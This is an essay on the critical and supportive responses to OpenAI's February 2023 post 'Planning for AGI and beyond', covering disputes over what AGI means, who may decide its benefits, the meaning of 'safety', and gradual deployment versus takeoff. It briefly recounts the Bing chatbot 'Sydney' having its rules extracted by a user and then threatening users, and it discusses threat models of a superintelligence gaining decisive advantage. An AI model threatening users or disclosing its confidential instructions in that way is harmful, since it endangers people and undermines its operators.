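# Responses to OpenAI's February 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond"

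## What the post said and who responded

On 24 February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a short post on how the company meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and introduce it to the world. He used AGI to mean AI systems "generally smarter than humans". No such system existed at the time, and researchers disagreed about whether the term described anything definite. OpenAI has never withdrawn the post. In March 2026 the company's About page still linked to it as "Our plan for AGI", according to a copy saved by the Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

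### OpenAI in February 2023

OpenAI had become famous only three months earlier, when it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request, on 30 November 2022. A million people signed up within days. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT...*, reported that Microsoft was investing a further $10 billion in the company, on top of $3 billion since 2019, in deals that valued OpenAI at just under $29 billion. Bove quotes Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune*, who described the unusual terms as OpenAI in essence lending itself to Microsoft until it had earned enough to repay the money and more.

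Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others launched OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before. By 2023 the nonprofit governed a company that took outside investment but capped investors' returns, and it could in principle overrule the company's commercial interests. OpenAI has since changed these arrangements, and the Longterm Wiki's copy of the post includes a note, dated 28 October 2025, that Altman's account of them is out of date.

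In early February, Microsoft gave a select group of users a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* described how Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, soon got the chatbot to disclose its confidential codename, Sydney, and what looked like its list of internal rules. The chatbot went on to threaten users. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm, includes its reply "My rules are more important than not harming you." On the day of Altman's post, Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported that Sydney had already unsettled users months before the launch.

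Many people therefore first learned of OpenAI's long-range plans while a product built on its models was misbehaving in public. Altman had already warned about AI at an investors' event on 12 January, where he said the worst outcome would be "lights-out for all of us".

### The plan in outline

Altman began with OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. He expected AGI to increase abundance, speed up the economy and help people make scientific discoveries, and he imagined everyone having help with almost any mental task. He also warned of misuse, drastic accidents and disruption of society. Because the possible gains were so large, he thought it neither possible nor desirable to stop AGI's development forever, so he thought society and the developers had to work out how to develop it well.

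The post then set out three principles. OpenAI wanted AGI to help humanity flourish as fully as possible, though it did not expect "an unqualified utopia". It wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be shared widely and fairly. It also wanted to get through "massive risks" by releasing weaker versions of the technology first and learning from them, so that there would be fewer situations with only one chance to get things right.

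The third principle became the core of the short-term plan. OpenAI would release successively stronger systems and gain experience of running them in the real world, a gradual approach Altman called "continuous deployment". He considered this the best way to "carefully steward AGI into existence" because a gradual transition would give the public, lawmakers and institutions time to see what the systems could do, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were still fairly low. He thought planning everything beforehand would not work, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He also thought wider use of AI would generally do good, and he wanted to encourage it by selling other developers access to OpenAI's models and giving some software away.

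Altman qualified this enthusiasm by writing that OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI. Some people in the field thought the dangers fictitious, he wrote, but OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He added that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing systems might shift, for instance if releases helped malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. He gave no threshold for such a shift.

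The next part of the short-term plan concerned alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Altman's example of progress was the step from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that continued a given text, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. He expected stronger models to require new alignment techniques, as well as tests to show when existing techniques were failing. OpenAI planned to use AI first to help people check the output of more complex models, and later to come up with new ideas for alignment. Altman saw safety research and the building of more capable systems as connected, because OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. But he added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase.

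Altman proposed that society agree on very wide limits to what AI systems may do, and that individual users decide what the systems do within those limits. He hoped the world's institutions would eventually set the limits. Until then, OpenAI would experiment with ways to gather outside opinion.

Altman then called for a global conversation about how to govern AGI and fairly distribute its benefits and access to it. He listed three features that he thought would keep OpenAI's incentives sound. The first was the stop-and-assist clause in its 2018 Charter, a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The others were the cap on returns and the controlling nonprofit, which could cancel the company's obligations to its shareholders if safety required it. He wanted developers to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.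 He thought they might later need outside review before training a system, and that the most advanced projects might have to agree to limit how fast their use of computing power grew. He also thought governments should know about training runs above a certain size, a proposal The Decoder covered under the headline *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*.

In the last part of the post, Altman wrote that the first AGI would be only a point on a continuum, and that progress would probably continue towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He warned that a superintelligence with the wrong aims could do grievous harm to the world, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology. He added that an AGI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Altman thought a slower transition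 from the first AGI to its successors would be easier to make safe, and that the leading projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

Some of the most contested material was in the footnotes. In the first, Altman listed several developments he considered lucky. One was that AGI seemed likely to require enormous computing power, which would let the world know who was working on it. He then sorted possible futures by how long AGI would take to arrive (the timeline) and how quickly much more powerful systems would follow (the takeoff). Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. They believed an early arrival would make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang, meaning spare computing power that could make AI improve suddenly once somebody found a way to use it. A slow takeoff would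 leave time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

In the post's second footnote, Altman described two ways OpenAI had changed its mind. It had not expected scale to matter as much as it did. When it realized this, it concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, so it adopted a new structure. It had also stopped believing that it should release everything it made, and now aimed to share access to its systems, and their benefits, safely.

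### The responses

Some readers welcomed the post. An opinion piece in VentureBeat quoted one tweet calling it a "must-read for anyone who expects to live 20 more years", and another thanking Altman for reassurance when "it was all getting rather scary". On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, someone had copied out the full text. One commenter there was glad that Altman had laid out his worldview more clearly and had put existential risk near the front, which DeepMind had not done as far as the commenter knew. But the same commenter called such statements "cheap words" and suspected that the argument for short timelines was a justification found after the fact.

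A much harsher reaction came within days from researchers who were more concerned with AI's present harms, and the power of the companies making it, than with any future superintelligence. Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, went through the post piece by piece in a Twitter thread, beginning with the verdict "From the get-go this is just gross". *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a profile published that same week, described her alarm at how readily people mistake chatbots for minds. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, had led AI ethics research at Google until the company forced her out (Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'*), and had since founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. She likened Silicon Valley to a cult of a "machine god" with manifestos that technology executives endorsed.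 She may have been thinking of Altman's acknowledgements, which thanked Brad Smith and Kevin Scott of Microsoft, among others, for reading drafts. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longstanding sceptic about OpenAI's methods, sided with Bender and accused the company of "delusions of grandeur".

Journalists soon picked up the tweets. VentureBeat's columnist compared Altman to a would-be biblical prophet and rewrote parts of his post in the style of the Book of Isaiah. The following week, Futurism's *Experts Slam OpenAI's Meaningless New Promises About AGI* reported Bender's thread at length, along with a tweet by Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who considered AGI a marketing term from science fiction. On 10 March, Daniel Bashir's *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet* (2023) questioned the term more mildly, suggesting that people might drop it and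 just say what they mean.

Other respondents took AGI seriously and feared that it could kill or disempower humanity. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, replied on 1 March with *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), which opens with an admirable but imaginary statement from ExxonMobil promising to act responsibly once climate change becomes a real threat. He thanked OpenAI for its statement but distrusted it. He also offered an explicit guess that the trouble with Bing had helped prompt the post by making OpenAI more receptive to safety researchers.

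Zvi Mowshowitz had a similarly mixed reaction in *AI #2* (2023), an early March issue of his newsletter on AI. He wrote his assessment before reading Alexander's and afterwards found the two "fully compatible". OpenAI's post pleasantly surprised him, and he singled out the pledge about existential risk as excellent, but he expected the safety plan to fail.

Nate Soares had seen the text before any of them, because Altman had sent him a draft. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. His *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023), dated 14 March in MIRI's blog archive, sets his notes on the draft beside the final wording. It contains a good deal of praise, including a "hooray" for the existential-risk pledge. But his general impression was that Altman had loosened some sentences to make room for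 other views without changing his own mind on the main disagreements. Soares then restated his objections more bluntly, in case politeness had hidden them. When OpenAI had earlier published its approach to alignment research, Rob Bensinger explained on behalf of Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky that they thought the approach mistaken but still wanted to give the company credit for stating a plan.

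On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The letter used Altman's remark about independent review as an argument for the pause.

Bender thought OpenAI was building ordinary software and advertising it in grandiose terms, while Soares thought it was building the early stages of something that might kill everyone. Neither trusted the company with the task it had set itself. Between them, the critics disputed three claims: that AGI was real and OpenAI was fit to oversee it, that gradual deployment was the safe way to reach it, and that OpenAI would keep its commitments when they conflicted with its interests.

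## Whether OpenAI was a fit steward and what it meant by safety

The people who thought OpenAI unfit to oversee AGI mostly said so in tweets, and tweets leave out steps. A full version of their case has five premises:

- "AGI" names nothing definite.
- OpenAI's systems are no step towards it.
- A private company has no authority to decide what benefits humanity.
- An ideology drives the project.
- "Safety" has come to mean protection from hypothetical future dangers, at the expense of people whom AI already harms.

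No single critic said all of this about Altman's post. The premises are also independent, since someone who thinks OpenAI is well on the way to AGI can still deny that the company has any right to build it.

### What "AGI" refers to

Giansiracusa, who called AGI "a sci-fi marketing ploy" in the tweets that Futurism quoted, denied that it was a scientific concept. He thought AI would keep improving but that there would be no magic moment when it turned into AGI. Sharon Goldman, the VentureBeat columnist who compared Altman to a prophet, could find no agreed definition of AGI, no agreement on how near it was and no way to measure whether somebody had achieved it. She also found no clear account of what it would mean for AGI to "benefit humanity", or of why humanity should want it if the risks were existential.

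Giansiracusa was probably wrong about where the term came from. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, traces it to 1997, when it was used in contrast to the rule-based expert systems then dominant in AI research. His point about marketing has better support. According to *Generative AI Business Models* (2024), the journalist Brian Merchant's report for the institute, OpenAI had no business model before it released ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Its leaders believed that AGI would solve this problem and bring profits, and they kept citing their pursuit of it to the public, partners and investors.

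OpenAI has also used the term "AGI" in more than one way. Altman's post defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans" but gives no test for this. The company's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) point to a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft settled on a much more exact standard, the ability to generate $100 billion in profit. (Alex Hanna is director of research at Gebru's institute.) A system could easily meet one of these definitions but not another. For example, it might earn $100 billion by doing one thing very well, or be smarter than most people but still need constant supervision.

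Definitions from outside OpenAI vary even more. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares several of them. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee, which rules out any system without a body. Other researchers leave out physical tasks altogether. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar suggested a test for a related idea, "artificial capable intelligence", in which a system has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that such disagreements come from people's values and that better measurement would not remove them. Defining AGI by economically valuable work, for example, assumes that other work matters less. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that the term's popularity creates an illusion of agreement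 about what researchers are trying to build.

A word can have clear cases without a sharp boundary, so none of this shows that "AGI" is meaningless. When Altman called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", he more or less accepted Giansiracusa's point about the magic moment. But the vagueness weakens any promise that depends on knowing when AGI is close, including the promise to become more cautious as it approaches. Goldman's complaint about missing measures is therefore the stronger form of the objection, and OpenAI has not answered it in its later publications. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* covered a more recent plan by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and explained AGI as AI that can do most cognitive tasks humans can, which is another standard.

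### Whether OpenAI's systems were a step towards it

Bender accused Altman of a "rhetorical sleight of hand" for introducing AGI as a hypothetical and then immediately treating it as something that has "potential". She was right about the wording. One sentence in OpenAI's post begins "If AGI is successfully created", and the next begins "AGI has the potential". But Altman still expressed some doubt a few lines later, when he wrote that OpenAI could not predict exactly what would happen and that its current progress "could hit a wall". Futurism overstated his position when it reported that he had called AGI unpreventable. He had said that society could not and should not stop its development forever, which leaves open the possibility that the research could fail on its own.

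Bender had a better target in the phrase "As our systems get closer to AGI", which presupposes that OpenAI's existing systems were progress towards it. She seems to have had something like this in mind when she wrote "Your system isn't AGI, it isn't a step towards AGI", and complained that Altman had presented the idea as if readers would simply accept it. Nobody claimed that ChatGPT was AGI, so the dispute was about whether it was a step towards AGI. Bashir was also doubtful, though less so. He thought transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, had fundamental limitations that separated them from anything one might call AGI.

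The critics' weakest claim in hindsight is that ChatGPT was no step towards systems that rival people at a wide range of intellectual work. By December 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These systems came out of the same line of work as ChatGPT. In 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that training larger language models, and then training them further, would lead anywhere near this, but the claim is now hard to defend.

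Bender's defenders have two replies left. The first is that performance is different from understanding. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (April 2025) described a debate on this question between Bender and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who had led a well-known paper claiming to find "sparks" of AGI in a language model. Producing a proof does not settle whether a system understands mathematics. But the changes Altman was planning for, in the economy and in science, depend on what the systems can do, whether or not they understand anything. The second reply is that nobody can measure progress towards something undefined. That may be true, but it counts against Bender's confident denial as much as against Altman's confident assumption.

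Bender and Hanna were no less critical in 2025. In January, on their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they treated Altman's statement that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI as a "fantasy story" and asked who was supposed to enjoy the abundance he promised. In June they called AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that would somehow bring endless plenty, and said it referred to no particular imminent technology. They also objected to the idea that a program good at predicting words could do important social and economic work, such as "doing science autonomously", filling gaps in social services and "solving" climate change. Their doubt about science looks mistaken after the mathematical results of 2026. Their doubts about social services and climate change have held up better, since a shortage of intelligence may not be why those problems persist.

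### The authority to decide what benefits humanity

Bender's opening tweet, which Marcus endorsed, also complained that OpenAI's people "think they are positioned to decide what 'benefits all of humanity.'" This objection applies whether or not AGI is hype. If anything, it gets stronger as the systems improve, because a company that builds something smarter than everybody decides far more on humanity's behalf than one that sells a mediocre text generator.

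Altman had a partial answer in the post. He hoped that the benefits and governance of AGI would be widely shared, and he wrote that humanity should determine its own future, that all efforts to build AGI should face great scrutiny, and that major decisions should involve public consultation. He did not claim that OpenAI should decide everything by itself, but he had already taken a position on the biggest decision, whether to build AGI at all, by ruling out stopping forever. He left room for slowing down and for limits on use, and the public could presumably be consulted about those.

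It is doubtful that the public would have chosen OpenAI's project. Mowshowitz, who shared few of Bender's other concerns, wrote that surveys showed AGI to be severely unpopular and wondered how that figured in OpenAI's thinking. In the same newsletter he discussed a Monmouth University poll in which only 9 percent of Americans expected computers with AI to do more good than harm, down from 20 percent in 1987. Respondents favoured a federal agency to regulate AI by 55 percent to 41 percent. The questions were about AI in general, so the results can't settle what people thought of AGI, but they give little sign that the public wanted OpenAI to go ahead.

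Companies don't need the world's permission to invent ordinary products, and a defender might say that OpenAI at least raised the question of permission. But Altman had said that AGI was not an ordinary product, and that OpenAI's decisions would need "much more caution than society usually applies to new technologies". If a technology needs exceptional caution because it could remake or end human life, the usual freedom to invent is a weak argument for letting its makers decide.

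If every definition of AGI builds in a view about which abilities are worth having, whoever chooses the definition has already partly decided what benefits people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that when large corporations are the only ones promoting a vision of how AGI will transform everybody's lives, power rather than legitimacy will determine whose values win. They recommend more democratic and participatory ways of deciding which kinds of machine intelligence are worth building.

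OpenAI has since moved closer to this language. At an OpenAI Forum event in February 2026, its chief futurist, Josh Achiam, said that making AI safe was a social as well as a technical problem, and that defining acceptable risk required democratic input. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* expresses the hope that "we collectively decide the path toward the future", while listing an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Bender's objection still applies until somebody outside the company has the power to block its decisions.

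### The charge of ideology

In her tweet about a cult that believed in a "machine god", Gebru also mentioned "universe flourishing", apparently echoing Altman's wish for humanity to "maximally flourish in the universe". She and the philosopher Émile Torres later expanded the accusation into a paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024).

The acronym stands for seven movements or sets of beliefs:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings;
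- extropianism, which looks forward to settling space and creating new, posthuman kinds of mind;
- singularitarianism, which expects people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
- cosmism, which is close to extropianism;
- rationalism, a community founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning;
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and reason to try to do as much good as possible;
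- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

Torres said at an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym began as a convenience, because listing all the overlapping ideologies after each influential person's name had become unmanageable.

The paper traces these movements back to eugenics. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres argue that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, that the other movements developed in close connection with it, and that discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ have survived among their members. They also find visions of paradise and apocalypse in all the movements, with AGI as a possible cause of either. They name Altman as one of the movement's figures. But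 they accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, and say only that the ideologies drive the race to build it.

Some independent evidence supports the connection Gebru drew between Altman and ideas of this kind. Mowshowitz notes that Altman had credited Yudkowsky with inspiring him to get involved in AI, and had once written a post on the dangers of machine intelligence that recommended *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It's much less clear what follows from the connection. An idea with an ugly ancestry can still be true, and whether AI could become generally smarter than people depends on what computers can do, not on who first raised the possibility.

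Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, grants that the label picks out assumptions that outsiders might miss. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, yet both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared a whole creed. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to enhance human beings or settle space. In Brennan's view the real disagreement is about facts, and whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years. The reception of Altman's post supports Brennan, because the label covers both Altman and some of his fiercest critics, including Yudkowsky, and so is a poor guide to who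 would approve of OpenAI's plan.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. Engineers judge whether a system is safe by testing it against its intended uses, as when they test a bridge against the load it must carry or a medical device against its purpose. AGI is meant to do anything, so nobody can list the uses to test. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, they conclude that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They recommend building well-defined systems with a limited scope.

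This is a serious objection to OpenAI's plan, since Altman was counting on tests and audits, but it may be too broad. Engineers can test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, even if they can't list everything else it might do. Passing would show that the system avoided those dangers under the test conditions, which is useful but falls well short of showing that it is safe. Some people in the movements Gebru criticises would accept her conclusion. *Two important recent AI talks*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared a talk of hers, predicted that many readers there would agree with the part on why AGI is inherently unsafe.

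Gebru's ideological explanation is a little at odds with Giansiracusa's commercial one, because people who run a cult believe what they preach, which a marketing ploy doesn't require. Gebru seems to hold both views. She said in an interview quoted in *When you talk about these systems as conscious* that the companies building these products were pushing the idea of superintelligence. Merchant's account of OpenAI suggests how both explanations could be true, since its leaders apparently believed in AGI and also found that the belief attracted money.

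### Two complaints about the word "safety"

Critics of OpenAI often say that the company and its allies have changed the meaning of "AI safety". Futurism and VentureBeat quoted tweets about the post from Bender and Gebru, but none of these puts the charge in those terms. Gebru had made a version of it three months earlier, in a *Wired* essay published the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) blamed effective altruism for a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'" Gebru's paper with Torres goes further, arguing in a passage Jaiswal quotes that companies pursuing AGI can present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while they make unsafe products, gather power and escape responsibility for harm they have already done.

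In response to the post, Bender wrote "There are harms NOW" and listed harms to privacy, the theft of creative work, damage to the information people rely on and the reproduction of biases on a large scale. In her view, an organisation that cared about benefiting humanity would not be making technology that did these things. She thought regulation should protect people from companies and governments that use "AI" to cut costs or dodge accountability, and that regulating future AGI missed the point.

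Altman's wording partly supports her. He mentioned bias and job losses, but as questions that society "will face", and he discussed them under the challenges of releasing products. He used "safety" mostly when discussing alignment and the incentives of companies racing towards AGI. He did not mention privacy or the ownership of creative work.

Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint about the post. His biggest worry about the introduction was that it described AGI's risks as "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". He considered this the language of AI ethics, which people now often called "AI safety", and thought it glossed over the possibility that AI would kill everyone. He added that Altman dealt with this danger far better later in the post. He had started calling his own concern "AI NotKillEveryoneism", a name others were unlikely to repurpose. Altman was writing for both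 sides but described the risks so broadly that he disappointed both, and each side thought the other had taken over the word "safety".

OpenAI's later *AI progress and recommendations* defines safety even more broadly, as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This covers harms ranging from stolen artwork to the end of the world, so it doesn't show which OpenAI would address first. Funding is a better guide to priorities. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, points out that since 2023 OpenAI has offered grants for technical work on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI, and that the foundation Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into safety research focused on alignment. AlgorithmWatch thinks this makes superintelligence seem inevitable and pushes other questions aside. Alignment receives substantial funding, but these figures alone don't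 show that the money was diverted from work on privacy or bias.

The disagreement sharpened a month after Altman's post, when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings together likely words without understanding them. The four rejected the letter. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed those recommendations. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*,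 that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have.

The ethics critics disliked both the letter, which asked companies to stop, and Altman's plan to carry on, for much the same reason. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* says that the harms come from the acts of people and corporations who deploy automated systems, and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Those demands would make sense even for a chatbot that barely worked, because it could still do plenty of damage once an employer or a government office relied on it. They make at least as much sense for the far more capable systems of 2026, which can imitate more people's work and produce more convincing falsehoods. Bender was wrong about where OpenAI's technology was heading, but the harms she listed did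 not depend on that prediction.

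## Whether gradual deployment makes AGI safer

Altman defended gradual deployment by arguing that lessons from weak systems would carry over to strong ones, that staged releases would give society time to adjust, and that safety research needed capable models to work on. He also argued that a short timeline with a slow takeoff was safest, partly because it would leave less of a compute overhang.

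The claim about overhang is more important than its place in a footnote suggests, because it is the only one that gives a reason to hurry. The others are reasons to release systems one at a time, which a company could do quite slowly.

### Takeoff and overhang

In a slow takeoff, AI would improve over years, with each system only somewhat stronger than the one before. In a fast takeoff, an AI that was good at AI research would design a better successor, which would design a better one still, and the transition from AGI to superintelligence might be very quick. Some people expect it to take months and others only hours, according to *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety...*, a February 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. AI-risk writers often call a fast takeoff "foom".

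The speed depends partly on how much computing power is available when the first AGI arrives. If the first AGI needs nearly all the computing power that anyone can assemble, nobody could run a version ten times as large until new chips, data centres and power stations were built. But if chips have become so plentiful that the first AGI needs only 1 percent of its owner's computing power, the owner could use the other 99 percent, called the overhang, to run 99 more copies that same day.

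Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI-risk commentators write, disagreed about whether this was what Altman meant. One had always used "overhang" to mean how much more developers could still spend on computing. If someone found the right algorithm before spending reached its limit, AI could improve suddenly. Short timelines make this kind of overhang larger, because in 2023 companies could still have spent far more than they did. Another reader thought Altman meant the effect of waiting, since after ten more years of better chips an AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader then suggested another meaning, the gap between the computing power used to build the first AGI and the smaller amount that more efficient designs would need. The reader thought shorter timelines do imply less overhang in that sense.

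The same reader pointed out that a "ten-year timeline" could mean ten years of steady research, or ten years without any research followed by a sudden success. Altman's argument works best against the second case, where research stops but chip production continues, and is much weaker against slowing both research and chip production.

### What Soares told Altman

Altman's draft said that OpenAI had to deploy weaker systems to "avoid" a "one shot to get it right" scenario. In his notes on the draft, Soares replied that this would not help with the one-shot problems he expected, and that it looked like a rationalisation for carrying on with the fun work of making AI more capable. In the published post, Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize", conceding that some such situations may remain.

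Altman had also written that a gradual transition would let OpenAI "learn as much as we can from our deployments". Soares pointed out that there were other ways to learn about AI systems, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Altman cut the words about learning and kept the rest of the sentence, which was about society and AI evolving together.

Soares agreed that safety and capability were often connected but thought capability had run far ahead. If capability had stopped improving that day, he wrote, alignment researchers would have had many years' worth of catching up to do. If it kept its current lead, or even a slightly smaller one, "we die". The final version of OpenAI's post includes a sentence, absent from the draft, saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. This only partly addresses Soares's concern, since a slight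 increase would satisfy it.

Altman also cut a sentence that referred to OpenAI's earlier plan for alignment research. Soares had objected that the approach basically would not work unless the early systems were already very aligned. A company would have to trust an AI before relying on its help to make AI trustworthy. But Altman still proposed elsewhere in the post using AI to come up with alignment techniques. Others also read drafts, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and two members of OpenAI's board, so the comparison can't establish which changes Soares prompted.

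Soares's main disagreement was that he expected sharp changes that had little to do with how a company released its products. He guessed that early AGIs would be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If a system can rapidly improve itself, years of careful chatbot releases beforehand won't make that change any smaller. He wrote that he was only noting this disagreement, not arguing for it, so his comments are better evidence of what Altman had heard than of who was right.

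He also liked much of the post, calling the stop-and-assist clause "really cool" and the cap on returns "rad". He agreed with Altman that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly fast. But he warned that his approval of a sentence did not mean he thought OpenAI's culture had absorbed it. As things stood, he thought the company was "on track to get everyone killed".

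### Alexander on burning timeline

Alexander's ExxonMobil comparison focused on the promise to become careful later. An environmentalist reading such a promise would wonder whether climate change became a threat at any single, easily noticed point, whether that point was still in the future, and why the company planned to keep pumping oil until then. Alexander saw the obvious reply that every bit of warming does some harm, whereas AI may be harmless until it reaches some dangerous level, so perhaps OpenAI could build "fun chatbots" now and worry later.

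Alexander argued that the chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they use up the time left to prepare. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus had put superintelligence at around 2043, which gave alignment researchers about twenty years. By the time he wrote, the forecast had moved to 2031, which left eight years. He suspected the forecasters had overreacted, and he didn't try to separate OpenAI's effect on the date from everyone else's. One reader doubted that OpenAI had sped things up by more than a year.

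Some effective altruists liked the comparison. Minh Nguyen, who had once organised a protest outside Exxon's offices, endorsed it in the replies to Akash (2023), in *[Linkpost] Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, and added that ChatGPT had drawn billions into AI from people who would otherwise have ignored it. Nguyen also mentioned a Peking University professor who had just told a Communist Party conference that China needed to commit fully to beat the United States to AGI.

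A commenter on Alexander's blog thought the comparison to an oil company was a bad one. The commenter wrote that ordinary oil business does harm, but OpenAI's ordinary business had not yet risked killing everyone. The commenter argued that a company whose work only becomes dangerous in the future can sensibly carry on now and be careful later, and that OpenAI would probably recognise the danger when it came. This is a good objection to comparing OpenAI to a polluter. It answers the point about time less well, because the commenter admitted that OpenAI had used some up. It also depends on OpenAI noticing the danger, which Alexander doubted.

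Alexander's other complaint was that OpenAI was not following its own argument. He thought a company that wanted society to adapt would release one AI, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had followed ChatGPT with Bing's chatbot within three months and was already planning to announce GPT-4. Another of his readers objected that society had never fully adapted to sugar, cars or social media either, so it was strange to demand full adaptation to AI. Alexander's standard was too high, but a company could wait for something more modest, such as an outside study of its last model, and he saw no sign that OpenAI was waiting for anything.

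He suspected that the people at OpenAI had better arguments than the ones Altman had published, and he tried to reconstruct them.

The race argument is based on the idea that safety researchers learn more from advanced AI than from primitive AI. Suppose the "good people" are two years ahead of their rivals, so they can slow down only once before the others catch up. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years to study how to stop chatbots saying bad words, while waiting until dangerous systems are close would give them two years to study how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons. On this argument, the good people should go at full speed for now and use their lead to slow down later.

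The compute argument is a longer version of Altman's footnote. Alexander imagined an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle and learn from, and one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not survive. A long gap between the two would be good. If researchers find all the easy software improvements early, further progress will have to wait for giant computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If they don't, the IQ 200 AI might find those improvements and jump to 1,000 before anybody noticed.

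The fire-alarm argument is that the world will take AI seriously only after something frightening happens, perhaps an AI killing a few people with a drone. Five years of warning before a hostile superintelligence would be much better than five months, and faster progress now might give the world more warning.

All three recommend giving up time now to get some of it back later, when it is worth more. Christiano had put numbers on this trade in a comment that another LessWrong reader brought into the discussion. Losing one year now and regaining half a year later breaks even if later time is worth twice as much. To come out ahead, the fraction of lost time regained, multiplied by the relative value of later time, must exceed one. If the whole twelve-year shift on Metaculus were real, faster research would have to win back more than six years if later years were worth double, or a little over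 one year if they were worth ten times as much. Christiano had some sympathy for the argument because he thought late safety work could be worth more than ten times what most safety researchers were doing at the time. But he believed that AI progress had probably gone from net positive to net negative around the time of GPT-3, in 2020.

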